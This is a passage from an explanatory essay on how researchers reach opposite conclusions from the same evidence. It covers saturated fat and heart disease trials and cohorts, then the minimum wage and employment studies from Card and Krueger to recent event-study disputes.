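In *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease*, Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues (2026) sorted 32 analyses by whether they found saturated fat harmful, neutral or beneficial. They classed Hooper's estimate of 0.83 (0.70–0.98) as evidence of harm and another review's estimate of 0.83 (0.69–1.00) as neutral. Most of the 32 were classed as neutral, but this count treats a tiny difference between intervals as a disagreement. It also includes the same trials many times, and the team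 acknowledges that it did not measure the overlap.

### Which trials to include

The AHA's estimate of 0.71 differs from the others mainly because of which trials it includes. Sacks and colleagues accepted only trials that kept people on the diet for at least two years, confirmed with blood or tissue tests that they followed it, and did not use large amounts of trans fat. These criteria excluded the Minnesota and Sydney trials and left four: Los Angeles, Oslo, the Finnish hospitals, and a British trial of soybean oil in 393 men who had survived a heart attack.

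Yamada and colleagues included the Minnesota and Sydney trials but excluded the Finnish study because it did not randomise patients. They also noted that only 36 percent of the men in one Finnish analysis, and 21 percent of the women in another, were in hospital for both diet periods. According to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*, Hooper and colleagues included Sydney but excluded Minnesota because its patients spent too little time on the diet.

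A rough calculation that weights each trial by its precision shows how much these decisions matter. It uses heart attacks and sudden deaths for the Minnesota trial, coronary deaths for the Sydney trial, and the main outcome of each AHA trial.

| Trials pooled | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Oslo, British, Finnish | 0.70 | 0.61–0.80 |
| Los Angeles, Oslo, British | 0.77 | 0.65–0.91 |
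| All four, plus Minnesota and Sydney | 0.80 | 0.72–0.90 |
| Los Angeles, Oslo, British, Minnesota, Sydney | 0.89 | 0.78–1.02 |

The top row comes close to the AHA's published figure. Replacing the Finnish study with the Minnesota and Sydney trials shrinks the benefit from 30 percent to 11 percent, and the remaining benefit could be due to chance. The result also depends on the formula, which here assumes that every trial measured the same true effect. That is doubtful because the trials tested different oils on different patients. A random-effects formula, which lets the true effect vary between trials, changes the result for all six from 0.80 to 0.85, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.08.

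Leaving out the Finnish study is easy to defend in a review of randomised trials, and the three remaining trials still favour vegetable oil. The case for leaving out the Sydney trial is weaker, because it depends on an amount of trans fat that nobody measured. Both teams chose their rules decades after the trials' results were published, so they knew which results those rules would exclude.

Reviewers also disagree about trials that changed several things at once, as Oslo did. In some of them, only the experimental group received advice to avoid trans fats. In *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat*, Hamley (2017) separated adequately controlled trials from those in which the diets differed in other important ways. The five he judged adequately controlled gave a ratio of 1.02 for coronary disease (interval 0.84 to 1.23). Mansfeldt and colleagues rated his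 review at high risk of bias, though they share some of his doubts about the evidence.

The Women's Health Initiative raises the opposite problem. It supplied nearly three quarters of the people in Steen's review but tested a diet low in all fats. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*, the Cambridge epidemiologist Nita Forouhi objected that the women cut their unsaturated fats by at least as much as their saturated fat. Yamada and colleagues excluded the trial for much the same reason. Forouhi supports the official limit on saturated fat and Yamada and colleagues do not, so their agreement on this point carries some weight.

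### Deaths or combined events

Yamada and colleagues chose cardiovascular death as their main outcome because some trials counted events that are open to interpretation, such as chest pain without electrocardiogram changes. This worry is reasonable for trials in which patients knew which diet they were on. In the Oslo trial, angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries) fell by 66 percent, far more than heart attacks did, and both groups had the same number of sudden deaths.

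The drawback is that deaths are rarer than other events, and most have nothing to do with the heart. *Reducing Saturated Fat Intake to Decrease the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, a summary of the Cochrane review for family doctors, gives 4,538 people with cardiovascular events, 1,096 cardiovascular deaths and 3,518 deaths in all. Suppose that the diets reduced cardiovascular deaths by 17 percent, the same as the reduction in combined events. Because these were about 31 percent of all deaths, total deaths would fall by:

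0.31 × 17 percent ≈ 5 percent

That corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. The reviews' results for total deaths were 0.96 (0.90–1.03) for Hooper, 1.01 (0.89–1.14) for Yamada and 0.96 (0.88–1.06) for Steen. All three intervals contain both 0.95 and 1, so the figures for deaths can't distinguish a useful diet from a useless one.

Critics reply that the effect on combined events may have looked significant only because the reviewers tested so many outcomes. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* notes that the 2015 version of the Cochrane review, on which the World Health Organization (WHO) relied, covered 12 outcomes and found a significant effect on only one, combined events. If the diets did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent significance level would be 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). But combined events had the most data of any outcome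 and was one of only three primary outcomes, for which the same calculation gives 14 percent.

*Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* raises a more specific objection, that Hooper's result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only trials that had lowered saturated fat. If the fat was responsible, those trials should show the benefit most clearly. But removing trials also widens the confidence interval, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the benefit disappeared.

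Two summaries for doctors describe the same review very differently. *Reducing Saturated Fat Intake* reports one cardiovascular event prevented for every 56 people in primary prevention trials, meaning trials in people without existing disease. In Bell and Culp (2022), *Reduction in Saturated Fat Intake for Cardiovascular Disease*, the benefits panel reads "No one was helped". That panel lists deaths, heart attacks and strokes separately and omits combined events.

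### Relative and absolute benefits

Steen and colleagues divided their results by people's initial risk of falling ill. Their clearest finding came from trials that replaced saturated fat mainly with polyunsaturated fat, in which the ratio for nonfatal heart attacks was 0.75 (0.58–0.99). The example below applies that ratio to two invented groups over five years.

| Per 1,000 people | Low risk | High risk |
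|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on the usual diet | 10 | 80 |
| Heart attacks on the new diet | 7.5 | 60 |
| Heart attacks prevented | 2.5 | 20 |
| People who must change diet to prevent one | 400 | 50 |

The relative reduction is 25 percent in both groups, but the absolute reduction is eight times as large in the high-risk group. Steen and colleagues counted a benefit as important if it prevented at least 10 nonfatal events or 5 deaths per 1,000 people over five years. Only the benefit in the high-risk group meets that standard. The estimate for that group is still imprecise, with an interval of about 1 to 34 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people.

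A longer period would change the conclusion about the low-risk group. Forouhi objected that five years may be too short and that doctors usually calculate risk over ten. If the low-risk group kept the same diet and risk for thirty years, the diet would prevent about 15 heart attacks per 1,000 people, which is above Steen's threshold. Tom Sanders, a nutrition researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that dietary advice aims to lower the average cholesterol of a whole population. Preventing 2.5 heart attacks per 1,000 people means little to any one person, but in a country with 40 million low-risk people it would prevent 100,000.

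### The argument from cholesterol

Besides the diet trials, defenders of the official advice cite separate evidence for each half of the diet-heart hypothesis. According to a WHO analysis that Yamada and colleagues cite, moving 1 percent of calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat lowers LDL by about 2.1 mg/dL. Replacing the saturated fat with monounsaturated fat lowers it by 1.6, and replacing it with carbohydrate lowers it by 1.3.

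Both drug trials and genetic studies support the claim that lower LDL prevents heart disease. Some people inherit gene variants that keep their LDL low from birth, and they have less heart disease. Parents pass on these variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without them resembles a lifelong randomised trial. The main assumption is that the variants affect the heart only through LDL.

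In the drug trials discussed earlier, each fall of 39 mg/dL came with 23 percent fewer heart attacks and similar events. If diet works the same way, moving 5 percent of calories to polyunsaturated fat lowers LDL by about 10.5 mg/dL, and the predicted ratio is:

0.77^(10.5 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.93

That is 7 percent fewer events. The Oslo and Finnish diets lowered total cholesterol by about 40 mg/dL. If nearly all of that was LDL, the same formula predicts 23 percent fewer events, which lies within the AHA's interval. The older trials made much larger changes than current advice would. Sanders estimates that saturated fat supplied 18 to 20 percent of calories when most of the trials were run but supplies 11 to 13 percent now.

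The objection is that LDL is only a surrogate outcome. Yamada and colleagues cite torcetrapib, a drug that lowered LDL by 25 percent but increased both cardiovascular disease and deaths. *Saturated Fats and Health*, a 2020 review in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, raised a further objection. It argued that in most people saturated fat increases large LDL particles, which have a much weaker link to heart disease than small, dense ones.

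Supporters reply that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which could explain the harm. They add that statins and other drugs that lower LDL in different ways do prevent heart attacks. On particle size, many lipid researchers answer that large LDL particles also enter artery walls and that the total number of particles matters most.

The reply about torcetrapib makes LDL a credible surrogate for most treatments, but it doesn't rule out a separate harmful effect of vegetable oil. Ramsden's group raised that possibility after reanalyzing the Minnesota trial, in which cholesterol fell but deaths did not. In the Cochrane data, trials with larger falls in cholesterol tended to show fewer cardiovascular events, which suggests otherwise, although *Reducing Saturated Fat Intake* notes that this pattern was not statistically significant.

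### The cohort studies

In a cohort study, researchers record what people eat and then follow them for years. In 2010 Siri-Tarino and colleagues pooled 21 cohorts with 347,747 people and found no significant link between saturated fat and coronary disease (relative risk 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.96–1.19). Chowdhury and colleagues reached a similar result in 2014 from 32 cohorts with 512,420 people (1.03, 0.98–1.07). Newspapers presented these findings as evidence in favor of butter.

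Sacks and colleagues answered that these analyses ignored what people ate instead. A 2009 analysis by Jakobsen and colleagues, which Mansfeldt and colleagues summarise, had estimated each replacement separately in 11 cohorts. When people got 5 percent of their calories from polyunsaturated instead of saturated fat, the ratio for coronary disease was 0.87. With carbohydrate it was 1.07. Suppose that people who eat little saturated fat fill a third of the gap with polyunsaturated fat and the rest with carbohydrate. Their combined ratio is:

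0.87^(1/3) × 1.07^(2/3) ≈ 1.00

A study that compared them with people who eat a lot of saturated fat would find no difference, even though both replacements affected risk. Later work examined different types of carbohydrate separately. A Harvard analysis reported by the Harvard Gazette (2015) linked replacing the same 5 percent of calories from saturated fat to a 25 percent lower risk when the replacement was polyunsaturated fat, 15 percent when it was monounsaturated fat and 9 percent when it was whole grains. Replacing it with refined carbohydrate and sugar was not linked to a change in risk. Dariush Mozaffarian, a co-author of Chowdhury's paper, accepted this explanation of the paper's null result. In the Harvard School of Public Health's *Fats*, he and his colleague Walter Willett favoured ending low-fat diets but said the null result did not mean that people could eat saturated fat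 freely.

This explains the null results well, but it doesn't remove confounding. A 2022 review by Reynolds and colleagues, also in Mansfeldt's tables, linked replacing saturated fat with monounsaturated fat from plants to 15 percent fewer deaths, and with monounsaturated fat from animals to no change. The main monounsaturated fat in both olive oil and beef is oleic acid, so the difference must come largely from something else in the foods, from the habits of the people who eat them, or from chance. The estimates for polyunsaturated fat could have the same problem. Mansfeldt and colleagues point out that these estimates also can't show whether saturated fat is harmful or polyunsaturated fat is protective, because a swap changes both.

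### Grading nutrition evidence

Medical reviewers usually rate the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE. Randomised trials start at high certainty, and reviewers lower the rating for faults such as imprecise results or a lack of blinding. Observational studies usually start at low certainty. Steen and co-authors, including Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, rated the certainty of the evidence for a benefit as low to moderate.

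Many nutrition researchers object that such standards suit drugs better than food. A drug company can give half its patients a placebo and see results within a few years, but nobody can disguise a substitute for butter at every meal for thirty years. Yamada and colleagues judged none of their nine trials to be at low risk of bias, partly because the trials had not been registered in advance. But eight of the nine had ended by 1992, and the main American trial registry did not open until 2000.

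Sacks and colleagues instead weighed all the evidence together, including animal experiments, feeding studies, diet trials and cohorts, and concluded "strongly" that replacing saturated fat prevents disease. Defenders of GRADE can correctly answer that an unblinded trial may mislead even when blinding was impossible, which limits how much confidence any single diet trial deserves. But the genetic studies, drug trials and cohorts have largely unrelated biases, so their agreement justifies more confidence than the rating of the diet trials alone would suggest.

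The ratings also depend on the outcome. *Saturated fat, the estimated absolute risk and certainty of risk for mortality*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports 16 fewer combined cardiovascular events per 1,000 people (moderate certainty) but 8 fewer coronary events (very low certainty). Both figures come from the same review of randomised trials.

### Common ground and the current guidelines

Both camps now accept that saturated fat raises LDL and that replacing it with refined carbohydrate or sugar does little good. Most also accept that polyunsaturated fat is the best-supported replacement. Mansfeldt and colleagues, whose team includes the journalist Nina Teicholz and other long-standing critics of the official advice, say dietary recommendations are best supported when they emphasise replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Yamada and colleagues are more sceptical and want new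 trials in people who already take statins, which lower LDL by about 50 mg/dL. The only trial of statin users in their review had 200 patients and very few heart attacks.

The two sides still disagree about whether the evidence justifies a numerical limit for everyone. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, released in January 2026, keep the limit on saturated fat at 10 percent of calories, as Mansfeldt and colleagues report. The AHA recommends 6 percent, and the European Food Safety Authority advises eating as little saturated fat as possible. American adults got about 11 percent of their calories from saturated fat when Sacks and colleagues wrote. By the formula above, cutting that to 10 percent by eating polyunsaturated fat instead would prevent between 1 and 2 percent of heart attacks and similar events, an effect far too small for any feasible trial to detect.

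Researchers also disagree about whether the source of the fat matters more than the amount. According to Undark (2026), Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, favours full-fat dairy, and so does Mozaffarian, who thinks some evidence shows a benefit. Willett agrees that low-fat milk has no proven advantage for controlling weight, but he considers dairy fat worse than fat from plants. On a 2,000-calorie diet, the 10 percent limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat, and three cups of whole milk contain roughly 14.

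## Minimum wages and jobs: thirty years of changing research designs

No American legislature has set minimum wages at random, so economists lack the kind of decisive trial that nutrition researchers could at least plan. They have to study laws that politicians passed for their own reasons. The federal government sets a minimum hourly wage, and each state may set a higher one. Since the early 1990s, economists have compared states that raised their minimum with states that did not, repeatedly changing their method to fix a flaw in the previous one.

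### Why theory does not settle the direction

In the competitive model, many employers compete for workers and each must pay the going wage. An employer with wage-setting power faces a different choice, because it can pay less if it accepts a smaller staff. Suppose a café earns less from each extra worker:

| Workers | Hourly value added by the last worker | Wage needed to attract this many | Increase in the hourly wage bill |
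|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.00 | $8 | $8 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $9 | $10 |
| 3 | $14.00 | $10 | $12 |
| 4 | $13.00 | $11 | $14 |
| 5 | $10.50 | $12 | $16 |

The last two columns matter only if the café has wage-setting power. If it can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage of $10, it employs five, since the fifth adds $10.50. A minimum wage of $11 makes the fifth worker unprofitable, so employment falls to four.

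If the café has wage-setting power, it hires three workers at $10 each. A fourth would come only for $11, and the other three would then have to get $11 too. The wage bill would rise by $14, from $30 to $44, but the fourth worker would add only $13. Under a minimum wage of $11, the café must pay the first three $11 anyway, so it hires a fourth worker, who now adds only $11 to the wage bill. A minimum of $14.50 would cut the staff to two with or without wage-setting power.

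Economists call the second case monopsony. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) recounts that economists long considered it a curiosity because few towns have only one employer of low-paid workers. Later theorists argued that employers can have the power to set wages even with many rivals nearby, because finding a job takes time and workers care about more than pay.

The competitive model predicts a loss but does not fix its size. Economists usually measure the size by the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in the affected workers' average wage. At −1, job losses cancel the group's gain in pay. In a simple competitive model with two inputs, labour and capital, it equals:

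own-wage elasticity = −(1 − s) × σ − s × η

Here s is labour's share in production, σ measures how easily employers can replace workers with machines, and η measures how strongly customers react to higher prices. The result is always negative, but it is close to zero if machines are poor substitutes for workers and customers keep buying when prices rise. A small job loss therefore fits either model, and only a clear gain in jobs would count strongly against the competitive one.

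### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania by telephone, once before the increase and once about eight months later. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one. The averages per restaurant were:

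| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the treated group minus the change in an untreated group over the same period:

0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 more workers per restaurant

The first subtraction removes any permanent difference between the states, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants, and the second removes anything that affected both states equally, such as a recession. The estimate depends on the assumption, known as parallel trends, that New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.16 workers each without the minimum wage increase. Most of the estimated gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, which a purely local problem could have caused.

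Card and Krueger also compared restaurants within New Jersey. Some already paid more than $5.00, so the law hardly affected them. Employment at the lower-wage restaurants did not fall relative to employment at these. Both comparisons concern a single law in a single state, so something else that happened in New Jersey that year could have affected the results.

### The payroll records

David Neumark and William Wascher doubted the telephone answers and collected payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains and states. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* (1995), they reported that employment changes varied three times as much between restaurants in the telephone data as in the payroll data. For comparable restaurants, the telephone data implied that employment in New Jersey rose by 17.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania, and the payroll data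 implied a fall of 4.6 percent. The version published in 2000 estimated the fall at about 4 percent.

Poor measurement alone does not explain the reversal, because random errors in the outcome widen the confidence interval without biasing the estimate. The errors in diet records, by contrast, shrink the estimate. The two sources also measured slightly different things, since the survey counted people and the payroll records counted hours. If an employer keeps all its staff but shortens their shifts, only the count of hours falls.

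Card and Krueger's reply, also titled *Minimum Wages and Employment* (2000), questioned where the records came from. The first set had been assembled by Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute, a group with restaurant-industry backing that opposed minimum wage increases. Neumark and Wascher had added others. Card and Krueger found that the job losses came mainly from the restaurants in Berman's set. They also examined payroll data that employers must file with the government, which covered far more restaurants, and concluded that the increase probably had no effect on employment, or possibly a small positive one.

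The exchange narrowed the disagreement considerably. Card and Krueger no longer relied on a large gain in employment, and Neumark and Wascher estimated a 4 percent loss after a 19 percent rise in the minimum wage. But data from two states were not enough to determine which of the remaining answers was right.

### State panels and the trouble with controls

Neumark and Wascher had already used a method that draws on many laws at once. In 1992 they assembled a panel, a dataset that follows the same states over many years, and estimated that a 10 percent higher minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 2 percent. The usual model for such data is a two-way fixed effects regression:

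log employment = state effect + year effect + β × log minimum wage + error

The state effect absorbs permanent differences between states, and the year effect absorbs national changes. The coefficient β is the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in the minimum wage itself. With two states and two years, the regression reproduces a difference-in-differences estimate. When many states raise their minimums at different times, it averages a large number of comparisons, some of which are misleading.

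Suppose employment in two states would have stayed at 100 without any increase. State A raises its minimum in year 2 and State B in year 3. In each state, the increase eliminates one job in the first year and three by the second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| State B | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Between years 1 and 2, State A loses one job and State B none, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, State B raises its minimum wage and State A serves as the control, although A is still losing jobs because of its own earlier increase. State B loses one job and A loses two, so the estimate is −1 − (−2) = +1. A regression with an indicator for having raised the minimum wage weights the two comparisons equally and gives an estimated effect of zero, even though both states lost jobs.

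In this example the flaw hides job losses, but under other patterns it can exaggerate them. Using American county data from 2001 to 2007, Mendez finds in the tutorial *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* that two-way fixed effects understate the effect by a third. Economists did not widely recognise this problem until the late 2010s. Their earlier, simpler objection was that states that raise their minimum wages differ from the others in ways that change over time, which a fixed state effect cannot remove.

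### Neighbouring counties

Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich (2010) tried to solve that problem by comparing restaurants in adjacent counties on opposite sides of a state border. Neighbouring counties have similar weather, customers and regional booms. A national two-way fixed effects regression on their data showed job losses. When they compared only counties within each border pair, they found that higher minimum wages raised restaurant earnings but had no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that regional trends had produced the losses in the national regression.

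Neumark, Salas and Wascher (2012), in *Revisiting the Minimum Wage-Employment Debate*, responded that the new designs discarded most of the available variation in minimum wages by comparing only neighbours. They also disputed that a neighbour was necessarily the best control, since a county across the border may depend on different industries, while a distant one may have had a much more similar history. Workers and customers also cross borders, so a law in one county can affect employment in the other.

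Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016), in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, answered with data on teenagers from 1979 to 2014. They argued that most of the apparent job loss reflected trends that had begun before the increases. To avoid choosing the trends by hand, they used LASSO, a procedure that keeps a variable only if it improves prediction enough to justify a penalty. The estimated effect was small. They also showed that employment was more similar, in level and changes, in neighbouring counties than in counties paired at random. That supports using neighbours for comparison, but Neumark's group wanted to know whether neighbours were better than the most similar counties elsewhere, which is a harder test than beating random pairs.

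Neumark and Wascher's *Reply to "Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies"* (2017) said that their critics had added nothing new on how the estimates depend on the treatment of state trends, and had ignored the evidence against close controls. Including or omitting these trends can bias the estimates. If a minimum wage slows hiring gradually, a regression that fits a separate trend to each state will attribute part of the slowdown to the trend. If employment in the state was already declining, a regression without the trend will attribute the decline to the minimum wage.

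Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *What's Across the Border?*, replaced the county pairs in the 2010 design with commuting zones that span more than one state. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people live and work. They argue that these zones define a local economy better, and that county pairs bias the estimate upwards. With this one change, the design showed job losses in restaurants.

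Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, had answered an earlier version. They compared the two sides of these commuting zones, one in a state that raised its minimum at some point and one in a state that never did. The gaps below are in logs, so 0.01 is roughly 1 percent:

| Year | Gap in minimum wage | Gap in restaurant employment |
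|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2013 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2019 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

Measured from 2013, the estimated effect of a 1 percent higher minimum wage on employment is (−0.05 + 0.04) ÷ (0.18 − 0.04), or −0.07 percent. Measured from 1990, it is (−0.05 − 0.07) ÷ (0.18 − 0.01), or −0.71 percent, ten times as large. Nearly all of the relative fall in employment happened before 2013, but the gap in minimum wages widened by only 0.03 between 1990 and 2013. Such a small increase is unlikely to have caused an 11 percent relative fall in restaurant jobs.

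A two-way fixed effects regression mixes comparisons from every pair of years, so the early decline affects the estimate. When Dube and colleagues left out the years before 2000, the job losses disappeared in commuting zones, county pairs and all states. Critics can object that Dube and colleagues chose this cut-off after seeing the data, but most of the large state increases came after 2000. Dube and Reich conceded that they would not have used a fixed effects regression in 2010 if they had known its problems.

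### Following 138 increases

An event study compares employment only over the few years before and after each minimum wage increase. The researcher treats each increase as a separate event and uses as controls only states that had no increase in that period. The years before the event provide a partial test of parallel trends. If employment in the treated state was already falling relative to the control states, the later decline may have nothing to do with the minimum wage.

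Doruk Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016. Earlier studies had mostly examined teenagers or restaurants, and so left out many low-paid workers. Cengiz and colleagues instead counted all jobs by hourly wage, from $4 below each new minimum to $5 above it. The jobs that disappear below the minimum will reappear just above it if employers only raise pay, but fewer will reappear if employers also dismiss people.

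In the version with the strictest controls, jobs equal to about 1.7 percent of total employment disappeared below the new minimum and almost exactly the same number appeared above it. The own-wage elasticity was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.06. Narrowing the range of wages also reduces confounding, because a boom or slump among engineers can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the minimum wage. But it requires assuming that minimum wages have no effect on jobs outside the range.

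Dube and Lindner reached a similar conclusion for restaurants in 2024 and recommended event studies as the default method. By then both camps knew the flaws in two-way fixed effects, so a common method might have brought their estimates into agreement.

### Job losses from the same data

The estimates did not converge. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, accepted event studies for the sake of argument, applied them to the same data sources and periods, and generally found job losses. They attributed the earlier findings of no effect to a few choices.

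One choice was to divide employment by the state's current population. Suppose a state has 1,000 residents and 600 jobs, and after an increase it has 990 residents and 594 jobs. It has lost 1 percent of its jobs, but the ratio is 0.6 both times. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez divided by a fixed population instead, and extended the count from jobs near the minimum to jobs at every wage. The table gives the average change over about five years after an increase, which raised the minimum wage by roughly 10 percent:

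| Percentage change in jobs | States weighted by population | States weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs, current population | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| All jobs, fixed population | −0.6* | −1.3* |
| Restaurant jobs, current population | −0.9* | −0.9* |
| Restaurant jobs, fixed population | −1.4* | −1.6* |

An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. The restaurant estimates are the strongest part of the case because, unlike the estimates for all jobs, their result doesn't depend on the population measure. With the current population and population weights, the own-wage elasticity for restaurants was −0.57. With a fixed population and equal weights it was −1.11, which means the lost jobs outweigh the higher pay.

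Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez also objected to how Cengiz and colleagues defined an event. Many states raised their minimum in several steps, so the years before one increase were often the years after another. They combined increases that fell within five years of each other, which reduced the 138 events to 80. With this change, the estimated restaurant job losses grew by about a third on average, and the suspicious declines before the events largely disappeared.

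Dube and Lindner had already combined increases in their own study, which covered 60 events. Their result depended on how they weighted the states. Restaurant employment relative to population fell by 0.09 percent with population weights, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 1.0 percent with equal weights. Leaving out California and New York, which supplied 5 of the 60 events, changed the population-weighted estimate to −1.05 percent. They also stopped following a state when the next federal increase approached, so only 18 events had a full six years of data. If job losses build up slowly, this makes the average loss look smaller than it is.

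### Which choices are right

Some of these choices change which effect a study estimates. Weighting states by population gives the effect on a typical resident of the states that raised their minimum wage, while weighting them equally gives the effect in a typical state. Both are legitimate. If California and New York did raise wages without losing jobs, an estimate that leaves them out is incomplete.

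City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) suggests that the two states lost fewer jobs because local wages were already high, so the minimum affected fewer workers. If so, earnings should have risen less there, but Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez estimate that restaurant earnings rose by 3.1 percent with the two states included and by 2.4 percent without them. Either employers there absorbed a larger wage increase without cutting jobs, as the monopsony model allows, or strong local economies raised both pay and employment. Under the second explanation, including the two states biases the estimated effect on employment towards zero.

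Whether to divide employment by current or fixed population depends on why people left. If they moved because a higher minimum wage eliminated their jobs, using current population hides a real effect. If they moved because of house prices, using a fixed population makes the housing market's effect look like an effect of the minimum wage. When areas were weighted equally, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage came with a fall in population of roughly 0.8 percent, but when they were weighted by population, there was no clear fall. It seems unlikely that the increase would drive out that many people, most of whom do not earn close to the minimum.

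Losses among well-paid jobs raise a similar doubt. Of the estimated 1.3 percent loss of all jobs, about 0.8 points came from jobs paying at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum, and only 0.5 from jobs below that level. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez point to research showing that minimum wages cause some firms to close, which eliminates better-paid jobs too. That can explain some of the loss, but it is hard to see why most of it would fall on workers whose pay the law did not directly affect. Cengiz and colleagues assumed that the true effect on these jobs was zero. If they were right, the jobs serve as a negative control, a comparison in which any apparent effect reveals bias. The estimated losses would then suggest that states that raised their minimum were losing jobs for other reasons.

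This objection is much weaker for restaurants, where many workers earn close to the minimum. But the 138 increases include those of the 1980s and 1990s, when, according to Dube and colleagues, restaurant employment was already falling in states that raised their minimum. It remains unclear whether the event windows exclude that decline. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan Roth thinks trends before the increases may be a larger problem than it appears in the paper's charts.

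Dube and his co-authors do not appear to have published a formal reply. City Journal noted in June 2026 that Dube's X account carried some prominent criticisms, and in September Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez posted the paper again with the same conclusion. In the meantime Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (2026), presented newer evidence without mentioning the paper. He compared 30 states that raised their minimum after 2013 with 20 that kept the federal $7.25. The changes are from 2013 to the average of 2023–2025:

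| Comparison | Restaurant pay | Restaurant jobs per resident |
|---|---|---|
| All states | +7.7% (±3.3) | +0.3% (±3.3) |
| Neighbouring counties | +4.2% (±1.7) | −0.5% (±3.2) |
| Reweighted control states | +7.2% | −0.6% |

The last row weights the 20 control states so that their earlier history matches that of the other states. All three comparisons avoid the troublesome 1990s, and their agreement makes a large loss of restaurant jobs unlikely, but they are less informative about a moderate loss. In the first row, the jobs estimate could be as low as −3.0 percent, and dividing that by the 7.7 percent rise in pay gives an elasticity of −0.39. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez got −0.38 when they weighted the states in Dube and Lindner's study equally.

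Dube's main comparisons also use population weights and current population, two of the disputed choices. He partly addresses the weighting in a separate comparison of 12 states that raised their minimum wage and voted for Donald Trump in 2024, a group that excludes California and New York. Restaurant jobs in those 12 states changed by −0.8 percent, plus or minus 2.9. This result makes it less likely that the two large states alone explain the lack of a clear effect since 2013.

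### Committing to a method in advance

Both camps chose their specifications after most of the data were available, so each can accuse the other of choosing the ones that favored its own view. Jeffrey Clemens and Michael Strain tried to prevent this with a pre-analysis plan, a public commitment to particular samples, comparisons and models, like the plans medical researchers register before a trial. They had already studied 2011 to 2015, and they committed to repeating the analysis as data arrived through 2019.

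Clemens and Strain followed young people with little education, using two large government household surveys. Economist Writing Every Day's *Clemens and Strain on Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2021) describes how they grouped the states that passed new minimum wage laws by the size of the increase and how early it was passed. The large-increase group included California and New York, which had legislated a path to $15 an hour, a total increase of more than 80 percent for some employers. States whose minimum rises automatically with inflation formed a separate group. Clemens and Strain compared each group with states that made no change, mainly using a difference-in-differences regression that controlled for local conditions such as house prices.

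Averaged over the planned specifications, large increases reduced employment among these young people by just over 2.5 percentage points, and the losses were greater after several years than at first. The estimates for small increases varied between surveys and models but averaged close to zero. This pattern fits the café with wage-setting power, which hired more people at a minimum of $11 and fewer at $14.50, but it also fits a competitive market in which small effects are hard to detect.

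Dube's later figures may not contradict this result, because they measure a different outcome. He found no loss of restaurant jobs in the states with the highest minimum wages, but restaurants could replace inexperienced teenagers with older workers and keep the same number of staff. Dube acknowledges that his data cannot settle the effects on particular groups. California and New York are among the states with large losses in Clemens and Strain's study, while in Dube and Lindner's they are the states that make the restaurant losses disappear.

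The plan kept Clemens and Strain from choosing a specification because they liked its result, but it could not ensure parallel trends. Legislators and voters had decided which states would have large minimum wage increases. If employment in those states would have followed a different trend even without the increases, specifying the regression in advance did not remove the bias.

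## Minimum wages and jobs: opposite summaries of the same evidence

Economists also disagree about what their published studies show overall. In 2019 Michael Reich told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, according to the best studies, a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate few or no jobs. The same year Michael Strain wrote that the weight of the evidence pointed to job losses too large to ignore. Two later reviews that tried to summarise the literature systematically seem to contradict each other.

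### Counting signs and measuring size

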